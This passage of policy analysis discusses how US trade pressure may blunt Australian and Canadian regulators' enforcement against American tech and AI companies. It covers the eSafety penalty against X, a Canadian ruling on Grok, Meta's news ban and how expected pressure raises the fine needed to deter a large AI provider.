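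Britain's original order to Apple would have affected users everywhere, including Americans, but its replacement reportedly covered only people in Britain. A safety regulator that sought worldwide changes might likewise be pressured to limit them to users in its own country. A chatbot rule can still work well with that limit.

Regulators have not visibly stopped acting against American companies. In 2026, eSafety won its penalty against X Corp, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled against X and xAI over Grok. The long wait for eSafety's court case over the under-16 rule has ordinary explanations, such as the difficulty of proving what was reasonable. But a regulator that decided not to open a case for fear of tariffs would probably leave no public record, so the effect of US pressure could be larger than the evidence shows.

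Meta's Canadian policy director expects trade talks to end the company's dispute over news, which has given Meta a reason to keep its news ban in place. An AI company could likewise hold out against a safety regulator in the hope that American pressure will end the dispute. If the large provider in the earlier example thought this pressure would halve its chance of a fine, the fine needed to make compliance worthwhile would double to about A$526 million.

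American pressure does most to protect companies with offices and revenue in Australia or Canada, the ones local courts could otherwise reach. A seven-person companion app would gain much less from it, since Washington is unlikely to start a trade dispute on its behalf.
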